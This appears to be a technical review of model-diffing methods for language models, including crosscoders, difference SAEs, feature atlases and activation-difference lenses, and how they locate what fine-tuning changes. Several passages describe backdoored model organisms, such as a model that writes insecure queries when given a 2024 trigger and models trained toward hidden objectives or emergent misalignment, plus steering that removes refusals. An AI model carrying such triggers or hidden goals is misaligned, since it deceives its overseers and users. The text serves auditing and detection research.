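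Two exclusive latents can even have an advantage if the models use a feature in overlapping but different situations. For example, both models might activate a refusal feature when a refusal appears in the text, but only the chat model when a user asks for something dangerous, and only the base model when a character in a story says no. Three latents would describe this clearly: one for the shared situations and one for each model's own. With the L1 penalty, the crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two latents, one for all the situations in which the chat model uses the feature and one for all those in which the base model does. This leaves room in the dictionary for another latent but hides the overlap.

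### Measuring how exclusive a latent is

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. Instead of trusting the fitted decoder norms, it takes a supposedly chat-only latent $j$ and measures how much of its chat direction is present in each model. For each model $m$, it finds the factor

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i^m\big\|^2$$

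where $y_i^m$ is a vector from that model on input $x_i$. No further training of the crosscoder is necessary, because the answer has a simple formula:

$$\beta = \frac{d^{\top}(Y^{\top} f)}{\|f\|^2\,\|d\|^2}$$

with the vectors $y_i$ as the rows of $Y$. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a latent that is specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one.

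Minder and colleagues calculate this ratio twice. To detect shrinkage, they set $y$ to what remains of the activation after subtracting all the other latents' contributions. In the first worked example, this remainder is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, so the ratio is 0.1, the true relative strength. To detect decoupling, they set $y$ to the crosscoder's whole reconstruction. If a second latent already represents the same feature in the base model, the chat direction appears in the base model's reconstruction and the ratio is high.

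The researchers count a latent as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. The feature at 10% of its chat strength would pass the first test, but the one at 35% would fail. Very few features may be completely absent from a base model, so the number of "new" features depends partly on the chosen thresholds.

### Limiting the number of latents instead

Minder and colleagues also propose avoiding the artefacts during training by using BatchTopK, which other researchers had developed for SAEs. BatchTopK directly limits the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of that latent's decoder norms, keeps the activations with the $n \times k$ largest products, and sets the rest to zero.

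Nothing now pushes the norms towards zero. In the worked examples, the fitted norms can be 1.0 and 0.1, or 0.4 and 0.14, so the second feature no longer looks exclusive. Decoupling also becomes less efficient, because when both models have a feature, a shared latent uses one of the limited places while two exclusive latents use two.

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs by training one crosscoder of each kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. They called a latent chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most 20% as long as its chat vector, and shared if the shorter of the two vectors was at least 80% as long as the longer one.

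| Latents | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 supposed chat-only latents failed the latent scaling tests, while most of the 134 passed. The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with nearly the same direction, which is direct evidence of decoupling. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests that both models have the feature but use it differently.

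Counting only the 134 would understate what the BatchTopK crosscoder found. Minder and colleagues compared its 3,176 latents with the largest relative norms against the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, and more of the BatchTopK latents passed the tests at every threshold they used. The result was the same in two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues used the L1 penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, so some of their exclusive latents may also be artefacts.

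The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were mostly interpretable. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and others to false statements by the user or personal questions about the model. Adding either of the first two to the model's activations while it answered "How do I make cheese?" made it refuse at first, though it eventually talked about cheese. It cited safety precautions with the harmful-instructions latent and objected to harmful generalisations with the stereotypes latent.

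Shared latents can also differ between the models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of them had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which leaves about 24,000 whose directions differ noticeably. A reviewer who read only the 134 chat-only latents could miss many of these differences. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents and acknowledge that they left the shared ones largely unexplored.

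### Do the exclusive latents matter?

A latent can be both interpretable and chat-specific without having much effect on what the model does. To test this, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations by adding a chosen set of latents $S$:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They put the result into the chat model's middle layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. If the chosen latents capture what makes the chat model different, the divergence should fall.

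The researchers ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 candidates by relative decoder norm and compared the top half with the bottom half on 512 conversations. They looked separately at the start of the reply, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the divergence there by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half at the start of the reply, and the two halves were about equal over full replies. When the same L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat latents, but ranking by decoder norm didn't identify them.

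Both crosscoders missed much of the difference between the models. Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 78% at the start of the reply, but by only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it captured. Some of what makes the chat model different is therefore missing from the dictionary and can't be found by inspecting its latents.

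About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the formatting tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Using the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Removing the formatting before comparing two models could therefore discard much of the evidence of how they differ.

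### Why exclusive latents respond to so many things

The artefacts only partly explain why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In comparisons of models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They traced this to competition for places in the dictionary.

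A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so training selects it over an exclusive latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. When the number of latents is limited, an exclusive latent has to be useful on many inputs to be included. Training can produce such a latent by combining several of a model's own features.

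Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in which they knew the true features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often. Dictionaries for real language models are much too small to hold all the features, so they resemble the second case. A crosscoder is therefore likely to omit a small difference between the models, such as a feature for one rare trigger, or merge it with another feature.

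The researchers' remedy is to designate some latents as shared from the start. These latents must use the same decoder vector for both models, and they receive a much lower sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|a^m - \hat a^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i\,\big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of designated shared latents and $F$ contains all the others. The designated latents incur only a small penalty for being active, so they can activate often and represent much of what the models have in common. This allows the exclusive latents to be narrower. Setting $\lambda_s$ to 10–20% of $\lambda_f$, with about 10,000 designated latents out of 250,000, worked well.

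With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, and most had a single recognisable meaning. In a comparison of a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, the exclusive latents mostly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. In a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" model, about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour. This is a large improvement on an ordinary crosscoder. Bricken and colleagues had reported that one found the relevant latents in this model but could not separate them from many irrelevant ones.

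In Anthropic's comparisons, the two models have almost the same number of exclusive latents, and many of these respond to similar contexts. This pattern remains unexplained, and the artificial data did not reproduce it. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training text removed about 20% of the exclusive latents but did not make the two counts less equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could produce the symmetry only by simulating features that were sometimes active in both models and sometimes in just one. This is very close to latent decoupling, which would create exclusive latents in pairs. But decoupling can't fully explain the counts for every model, because the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

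Several later designs build on these remedies. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines designated shared latents with BatchTopK, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to very narrow fine-tuning.

### Training an SAE on the difference

All crosscoders use most of their capacity on what the two models share, although the researcher only wants to know what changed. A difference SAE removes the shared part beforehand. It is an ordinary SAE whose input is

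$$\Delta(x) = a^{\text{ft}}(x) - a^{\text{base}}(x)$$

If both models represent French text identically, the subtraction cancels that part of the activation and no latent needs to describe it.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the difference SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder, again on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. When the researchers added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base activations, the difference SAE closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. They also tested each method's error, the part of the difference it left out, on its own. The crosscoder's error closed 60% of the gap and the difference SAE's error closed 30%. (Each method's two percentages need not add up to 100, because the effects on the predictions are not additive.) A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%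 of the gap, so the advantage does not come from a larger dictionary.

The researchers also co-wrote the paper that repaired the crosscoder, but after this comparison they doubted that crosscoders should be the default. They also found interpretable chat-specific latents by training an ordinary SAE on the chat model and then applying latent scaling, but these closed much less of the gap than the difference SAE's latents did. This approach may also overlook old features that the chat model uses in new contexts.

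A difference SAE still has thousands of latents, and a reviewer needs to know which ones affect behaviour. *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025), which came out of a two-week research sprint, proposes a way to select them. The researchers choose a token where the base and chat models make very different predictions. For every decoder vector $v$, they then compute

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\big)$$

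where $p_{\text{base}}(\lambda, v)$ is the base model's prediction after adding $\lambda v$ to its middle layer. The most negative value indicates the latent that would bring the base model closest to the chat model, at least for a small change.

In one example, the chat model was partway through refusing an inappropriate request and its next word was "you", while the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Steering the base model with the selected latent made it predict "you" with a probability of 0.9 and halved the divergence between the models. The same method found a latent for role-play. Subtracting it removed role-play from the chat model's answers, and adding it made the model comply with a role-play request that it had refused.

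Another latent seemed to suppress a phrase rather than add one. A hybrid of the two models continued "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns" 42% of the time, and adding the latent reduced this to 2%. Such an effect would be hard to find from a list of the texts that activate each latent, because the list shows when a latent is active but not what it suppresses. The researchers describe all these findings as preliminary.

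*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested difference SAEs on a model organism with 360 million parameters. The model writes database queries with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe ones when the year is 2023. Kumar scored how well the best single latent separates prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

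The score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where its activation was highest. That is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could count as active on only a quarter of them.

The crosscoder's failure is less informative. Kumar's version left the decoder norms out of the penalty, although including them is what produces exclusive latents. Both methods were also trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on about 200 million. Choosing the best latent required knowing which prompts contained the trigger, which an auditor would not know. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate a planted behaviour, but not that an auditor would recognise the right latent among thousands.

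### Costs and blind spots

For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate that training one crosscoder takes about 10 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, and that collecting the activations takes 8 hours per model on a faster H100. Fitting the factors for latent scaling took another 6 hours on an H100. All their experiments need about 180 hours on an H100, and working with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes two and a half to three times as much compute.

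| Method | Training for one comparison | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | Four fine-tuning runs, starting from an SAE for the base model | Behaviour that is absent from the text; changes due to the text alone |
| L1 crosscoder | One dictionary, at about the cost of two SAEs of the same size | Shared features that look exclusive; rare features of one model |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | The same | Rare features of one model; changes within shared latents |
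| Difference SAE | One SAE | Whether a feature is new or only stronger |

Stage-wise diffing can reuse its first SAE for every later version of the same base model, so later comparisons take less compute. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which applies the method to models that learn to handle images, argues that it also shows how the direction of each latent changes, which a crosscoder's shared decoder would average out. That objection doesn't apply to the crosscoders described here, which have a separate decoder for each model. Their limitation is that both models share one activation for each latent, so a single latent can't represent a feature that the two models use on different inputs.

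A difference SAE is trained only on the change in activation, so it can't distinguish a rise in the French feature from 0 to 1 on one text from a rise from 4 to 5 on another. The first might be a new use of the feature and the second only a slight strengthening of an old one. Crosscoders do use the base model's activation, but Minder and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one with a new pattern of activity either. Subtraction also makes sense only if the two models use compatible directions, which is plausible for a base model and its fine-tuned version but not for models trained separately.

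For a fine-tuned model whose base is available, a difference SAE looks like the best starting point. It takes the least compute to train from scratch, and it captured the most behaviour in the one direct comparison on chat models. But that comparison covered only one layer of one small pair of models, and it did not include a crosscoder with designated shared latents.

None of these methods traces the connections between features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the differences they find reflect changes in how the models compute or only in how they represent things. Fine-tuning could leave every feature in the middle layer unchanged and alter only which later features depend on them. Comparing the middle layers would then find no difference, even though the two models could give different answers.

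## Can models with different architectures be compared?

A base model and its fine-tuned version have matching layers, read the same tokens and mostly use the same directions in the residual stream. None of this holds for models from different companies, or for a new model trained from scratch.

Two models without a common ancestor may have different numbers of layers and do similar work at different depths. Researchers usually take a layer at about the same relative depth in each and hope that the two are comparable. The models may also split text differently, so that "1989" is a single token in one and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The directions in their activation spaces are unrelated, and the vectors may differ in length. The residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 entries, while that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096. A difference SAE can't be used here because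 one model's activations can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other's.

A crosscoder can still work in principle, because a latent's two decoder vectors don't have to point in similar directions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and then on the OpenAI and DeepSeek models.

They first had to decide which tokens to pair. Their algorithm moves through both versions of a text and compares the next token from each. If the two don't match, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until they do. In the example above, it would compare "1989" with "198", extend the second to "198" plus "9", and find a match. They then keep the activation at the last token on each side, hoping that attention has gathered the meaning of the whole stretch there. The matching worked for 99%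 of 1,000 sample texts, and most failures involved emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters.

The algorithm also skips special tokens, such as the markers around a user's message. This could lose important information, because Minder and colleagues found that many of Gemma's chat-specific latents were active mainly on such markers.

### Reserving latents for each model

Ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents over exclusive ones. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an account of the same work for general readers, compares this to a bilingual dictionary that must give a translation for every word. Such a dictionary would translate the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for new words would miss it.

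Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) therefore divides the dictionary before training into shared latents $S$, latents $E_A$ for model A and latents $E_B$ for model B. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstructions are

$$\hat a^A = \sum_{i \in S \cup E_A} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat a^B = \sum_{i \in S \cup E_B} f_i\, d_i^B$$

A latent in $E_A$ takes only model A's activations as input, and its decoder vector for model B stays at zero, so model B's reconstruction error does not affect what the latent learns. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with about 6,550 reserved for each model. Training used BatchTopK and 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats.

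To test whether the reserved latents hold real differences between models, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial data in which the differences were known. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each of the two simulated models had 51 concepts that the other lacked. They scrambled the second model's directions with a random linear map and a shift to imitate a separately trained network. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

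The DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, as is likely for real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. The DFC also did better than a crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed. That comparison is a weak test, because the crosscoder's shared decoder vectors do not suit two models with unrelated directions.

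In exchange, the rate of false positives was generally higher. Some of the supposedly exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, since missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This is reasonable if there are few enough alarms for someone to check.

### Testing the match between two models

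The comparison also depends on the shared latents. If they pair unrelated directions, a latent could look exclusive simply because the crosscoder failed to match it. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the pairing by translating steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They took three vectors, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, that another method had found in Llama without any dictionary. For each vector $v^A$, they selected the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it and averaged the matching Qwen vectors:

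$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos\big(d_i^A,\, v^A\big)$$

They then scaled the result to the length of the original vector. One translated vector made Qwen sycophantic and another made it invent Nobel Prize winners, as the original vectors had done with Llama. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic, while its translation made Qwen manipulative. No single latent could explain the transfer, since the highest similarity between any latent and any of the three vectors was 0.38. The evidence is sample replies rather than a success rate, but the shared latents are unlikely to be badly matched throughout.

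The relative decoder norm is no longer informative for the reserved latents, because the design fixes it at 0 or 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken replaced it with an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They used model stitching, which trains a simple map $T(x) = Wx + b$ to predict one model's activations from the other's. They translated a latent's decoder vector with this map, then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect does not carry over at all.

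After removing latents that were inactive, uninterpretable or had no clear steering effect, they compared the DFC's reserved latents with the 500 latents per model that an ordinary crosscoder marked as most exclusive. More of the DFC's latents scored 5, while many of the ordinary crosscoder's latents scored 1. The shared latents of the two designs had almost the same scores, so the DFC seems better at isolating directions that a simple map can't translate.

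A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama latent made Llama write about floating islands. Its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the latent counted as highly exclusive, although Qwen can presumably represent an island. Other latents with the top score, chosen at random, include ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen.

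The published formula for translating a vector may contribute to such failures. It gives $Wd + b$ for a decoder vector $d$, but steering adds $d$ to an existing activation, and the constant should then cancel:

$$T(x + d) - T(x) = W d$$

If the experiments used the formula as written, every translated vector contained the same unrelated component $b$. That could explain why Qwen began repeating itself about "the user" in three of the five published examples, but the examples don't prove it. This error would affect both kinds of crosscoder, so it would cast more doubt on the individual scores than on the comparison between the designs.

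### What the reserved latents did

Jiralerspong and Bricken highlight a small number of latents with clear effects:

| Model | Latent | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Gives propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square | Discusses the events, which it normally refuses to do |
| Qwen3-8B | Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese foreign lending (one latent each) | Volunteers the party's position when asked what is on its mind | No interpretable effect |
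| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Asserts that the United States is superior | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts song lyrics, but mostly invents them |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | CCP alignment | Gives propaganda-like answers | Gives less censored answers |

Another GPT-OSS latent made the model claim to be ChatGPT. The researchers measured the effects of the main latents with sets of 30 prompts. For the CCP latent in Qwen and the exceptionalism latent in Llama, they also tried steering the other model in the pair and found almost no effect.

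These latents clearly influence what the models write, but the evidence may not fully support their names. The automatic description of Qwen's CCP latent covers human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, but not taking the party's side. A latent that only recognises these topics could also produce refusals, if Qwen has learned to refuse whenever they come up. The DeepSeek result is also a weaker replication than it appears, because DeepSeek made that model by further training a Qwen3-8B model.

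The researchers already suspected political differences from earlier work on censorship in a DeepSeek model. Only the copyright latent revealed a behavioural difference they say they had not known about. Anthropic adds that the method does not show whether such a latent came from a deliberate choice by the developer or from the training data.

### How much of the exclusivity comes from the design?

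The latents highlighted in the comparison of Llama and Qwen are only five of about 13,100 reserved latents. Of the 13,100, 9,262 were both active and interpretable. That was too many to review by hand, so Claude Opus 4.1 read the descriptions and flagged 251 Qwen latents and 351 Llama latents as potentially important. Most of the flagged latents concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other topics that any developer's safety training would cover.

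Many of these topics appeared among both models' "exclusive" latents, including hacking, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety training, although the two models refused such requests in similar ways. The models may implement the same behaviour differently, as Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest. The crosscoder may also have failed to match the latents. A DFC reserves the same number of latents however many differences there are, and training uses them for whatever improves the reconstruction. If Llama and Qwen each had only 500 real differences, about 6,000 reserved latents per model would still be available for something else.

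When Jiralerspong and Bricken call a CCP latent exclusive to Qwen, they claim only that Llama has no single direction that corresponds to it. Even if they are right, Llama could still encode information about the party's positions.

They also repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with different random seeds and fewer reserved latents. A CCP latent appeared in all five runs and an American exceptionalism latent in four, but the Taiwan and Hong Kong latents appeared in only two each. The CCP latents also differed between runs, and the description of one covered authoritarian and communist governments in general. An ordinary crosscoder also found a latent of this broader kind, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a reviewer reading the most exclusive latents first would probably not have reached it.

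The DFC is therefore best suited to producing a list of candidates for further tests, as its developers recommend. It isn't a general replacement for the methods used on fine-tuned models. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, it produced mirrored latents on the two sides, a problem Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also encountered. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied it to frontier models.

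### Comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one

Differences in data and training make it hard to tell what architecture contributes. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* removes much of this difficulty by training a small mixture-of-experts model and a small dense model on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Both models have five layers and use the same number of parameters on each token.

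Marmik Chaudhari, Nishkal Hundia and Idhant Gulati first trained an ordinary crosscoder on the output of the third layer. It classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the researchers concluded that it overestimated how much the models have in common. This does not follow, because we would expect perpendicular vectors in separately trained models even for a feature that both have.

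Their final version combined BatchTopK with designated shared latents and explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. It had 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. The designated shared latents had nearly identical directions in both models, but the design forces this. The relative decoder norms did not fall into three clear groups, so the counts depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

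Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer and more specialised features of its own. But its exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, so they could equally be broad or combine several features. The researchers leave interpreting the latents to future work. The crosscoder also received only the layer's combined output, so the experiment can't show whether individual experts have recognisable functions.

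### One dictionary for many models

Comparing models in pairs takes a lot of compute as their number grows, since ten models already form 45 pairs. For each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's pairs, collecting the activations took about 24 hours on three H100 chips, training one crosscoder took another 24 hours on a single chip, and interpreting the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude. The latents also don't correspond across comparisons, so latent 5,000 in one is unrelated to latent 5,000 in the next.

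A single dictionary for many models would solve the second problem. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one in which each model has its own encoder and decoder, and the latents computed from any one model must also reconstruct the other models' activations. This requires training all the encoders and decoders together. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes training the dictionary, called an atlas, once on a panel of models and then attaching each new model with little compute. Researchers interpret the atlas's latents once and use the same descriptions for every later model.

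Attaching a model requires fitting only a new decoder. The panel models and the new model read the same text. The atlas computes its latent activations $z(x)$ from the panel alone, and a linear regression finds the decoder $D$ that best predicts the new model's activations $h(x)$:

$$D = \arg\min_{D'} \sum_x \big\|h(x) - D'\,z(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|D'\|^2$$

The second term keeps the decoder vectors from growing too large. If the atlas has a latent for Texas, the regression finds the direction in which the new model's activations shift when the panel models are processing Texas. Because the new model does not affect $z(x)$, a feature unique to it can't activate a latent of its own.

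Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases, each with 65,536 latents and a panel of four models, leaving out Mistral from one and Qwen from the other. They then attached the missing model. Since each of these two models was a panel member in the other atlas, the results can be compared:

| Model | Role | Variance unexplained | Increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
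|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Panel member | 35% | 0.08 |
| Mistral | Attached later | 59% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | Panel member | 53% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 | Attached later | 73% | 1.04 |

The atlas misses more than half of the variance in both attached models, averaged over the dimensions of the residual stream. Mistral still predicts text fairly well from the variance the atlas captures, but Qwen does not. Wu and Che take Qwen's poor fit as a sign that much of the model lies outside what the panel covers. However, the unexplained variance rose slightly less for Qwen than for Mistral, by 20 percentage points compared with 24. Qwen's worse predictions could instead come from a few dimensions with extremely large activations, which Wu and Che found the hardest to reconstruct even when Qwen was in the panel.

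Steering experiments give better evidence that some atlas latents carry over. Wu and Che selected latents that distinguish refusing from complying and steered the attached models with the fitted decoder vectors. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### What the atlas leaves out

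To look for features that the panel lacks, Wu and Che trained a small SAE on the residual, $h(x) - D\,z(x)$. They tested this method on Mistral and Qwen models fine-tuned to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In every run, this SAE's best latent for separating answers that showed the objective from ordinary answers was related to the objective. In Mistral, the first related latent ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder that compared the model with Llama. Suppressing the top six residual directions eliminated the planted behaviour, though it could make the answers generic.

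This ranking requires prompts that already trigger the objective, which an auditor would not normally have. The residual SAE also had an advantage in its training data. In the Lunaria test on Mistral, 59% of the SAE's training tokens came from the transcripts meant to show the objective. The rival dictionaries trained on 400 million tokens, far more than these transcripts contain, so the difference in rank may be partly due to the choice of training text.

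Reusing the atlas still saves a lot of training. Attaching the modified Mistral took a regression on 52,622 tokens, and the residual SAE needed 360 transcripts. But the regression has fewer tokens than the atlas has latents. Any latent that is inactive on those tokens gets a decoder vector of zero, so the new model can appear to lack a rare feature because the text did not include it. These figures also exclude training the atlas on 150 million tokens and running all four panel models on each new text an auditor wants to read. Broader residual SAEs for Mistral and Qwen took another 2 to 5 million training tokens each, and their latents have no descriptions from the panel to reuse.

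The choice of panel also affects which latents count as unusual. Wu and Che found residual latents in Qwen that they had not planted, related to emergency powers, media suspension, and law and order. Suppressing these latents lowered the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% on a set of political prompts. The other four models came from Western developers, and Wu and Che acknowledge that a panel with models more closely related to Qwen might have absorbed these latents into the atlas. A fault shared by every model in the panel would also count as normal.

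## What can a comparison reveal about a model trained for one narrow purpose?

Model organisms let researchers check a comparison against a known answer, whereas nobody has a complete list of what ordinary chat training changes. Most of the model organisms in recent tests come from narrow fine-tuning, which uses many examples of a single kind. Four kinds are common:

| Kind | Training data | Resulting trait |
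|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented documents that repeat a few false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F | The model treats the claims as true |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports | The model also behaves badly on other subjects |
| Subliminal learning | Number sequences that never mention animals | The model prefers cats |
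| Taboo | A guessing game | The model gives hints about a secret word but never says it |

### Reading the average difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the seven models they were based on, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the 33 had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played Taboo and one preferred cats. The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), uses none of the fine-tuning data.

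Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each position $j$, the researchers subtract one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and average the result over all $N$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out. The remaining vector is what fine-tuning adds regardless of topic. Five tokens from a random web page are rarely about cakes, so any sign of baking in this vector must come from the fine-tuning.

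The researchers translated the vector into words in two ways. The logit lens sends it directly through the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for every possible next token. Patchscope, which gave better results here, uses a prompt that repeats several words in the form "word → word" and ends with a question mark. The vector replaces the activation at the end of the prompt, and the model tends to continue with a word that matches the vector. For the cat-loving model, the most likely continuation was another arrow, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were in the top ten. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". A language model given the training subject judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position to be relevant, depending on the model studied and the kind of training.

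The vector can also steer the model's output. The researchers added it at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 unrelated requests, making it as strong as they could while keeping the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". Steered answers generally resembled the fine-tuning data much more than ordinary answers did.

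### Letting an agent guess the purpose

To test whether this information would help an auditor, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave it to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent saw the token lists and, for each of the 20 requests, one steered and one unsteered answer. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning was for. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details, such as the oven temperature. A second agent saw only the models' outputs, including unsteered answers to the same requests.

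| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the 33 models, except the last, which can't be because a single model would be 3%. The agent with ADL therefore usually found the subject, but in most cases not the details. The outputs-only agent did very well on the Taboo models, which openly offer to play the game. ADL's advantage remained when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used different graders.

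In these experiments, the fine-tuned models started from chat models. The researchers also compared some of them with the original base models, so that the difference included all the chat training. Across five sets of false facts in two models, the agent did about as well as before. The short, narrow training had left a stronger trace than the much broader chat training. This makes the planted trait easy to find, but it suggests that these models are a poor imitation of ordinary fine-tuning.

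### The overfitting objection

Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making baking words more likely in every context. The training data has no texts about other subjects, such as football, where doing this would increase the loss.

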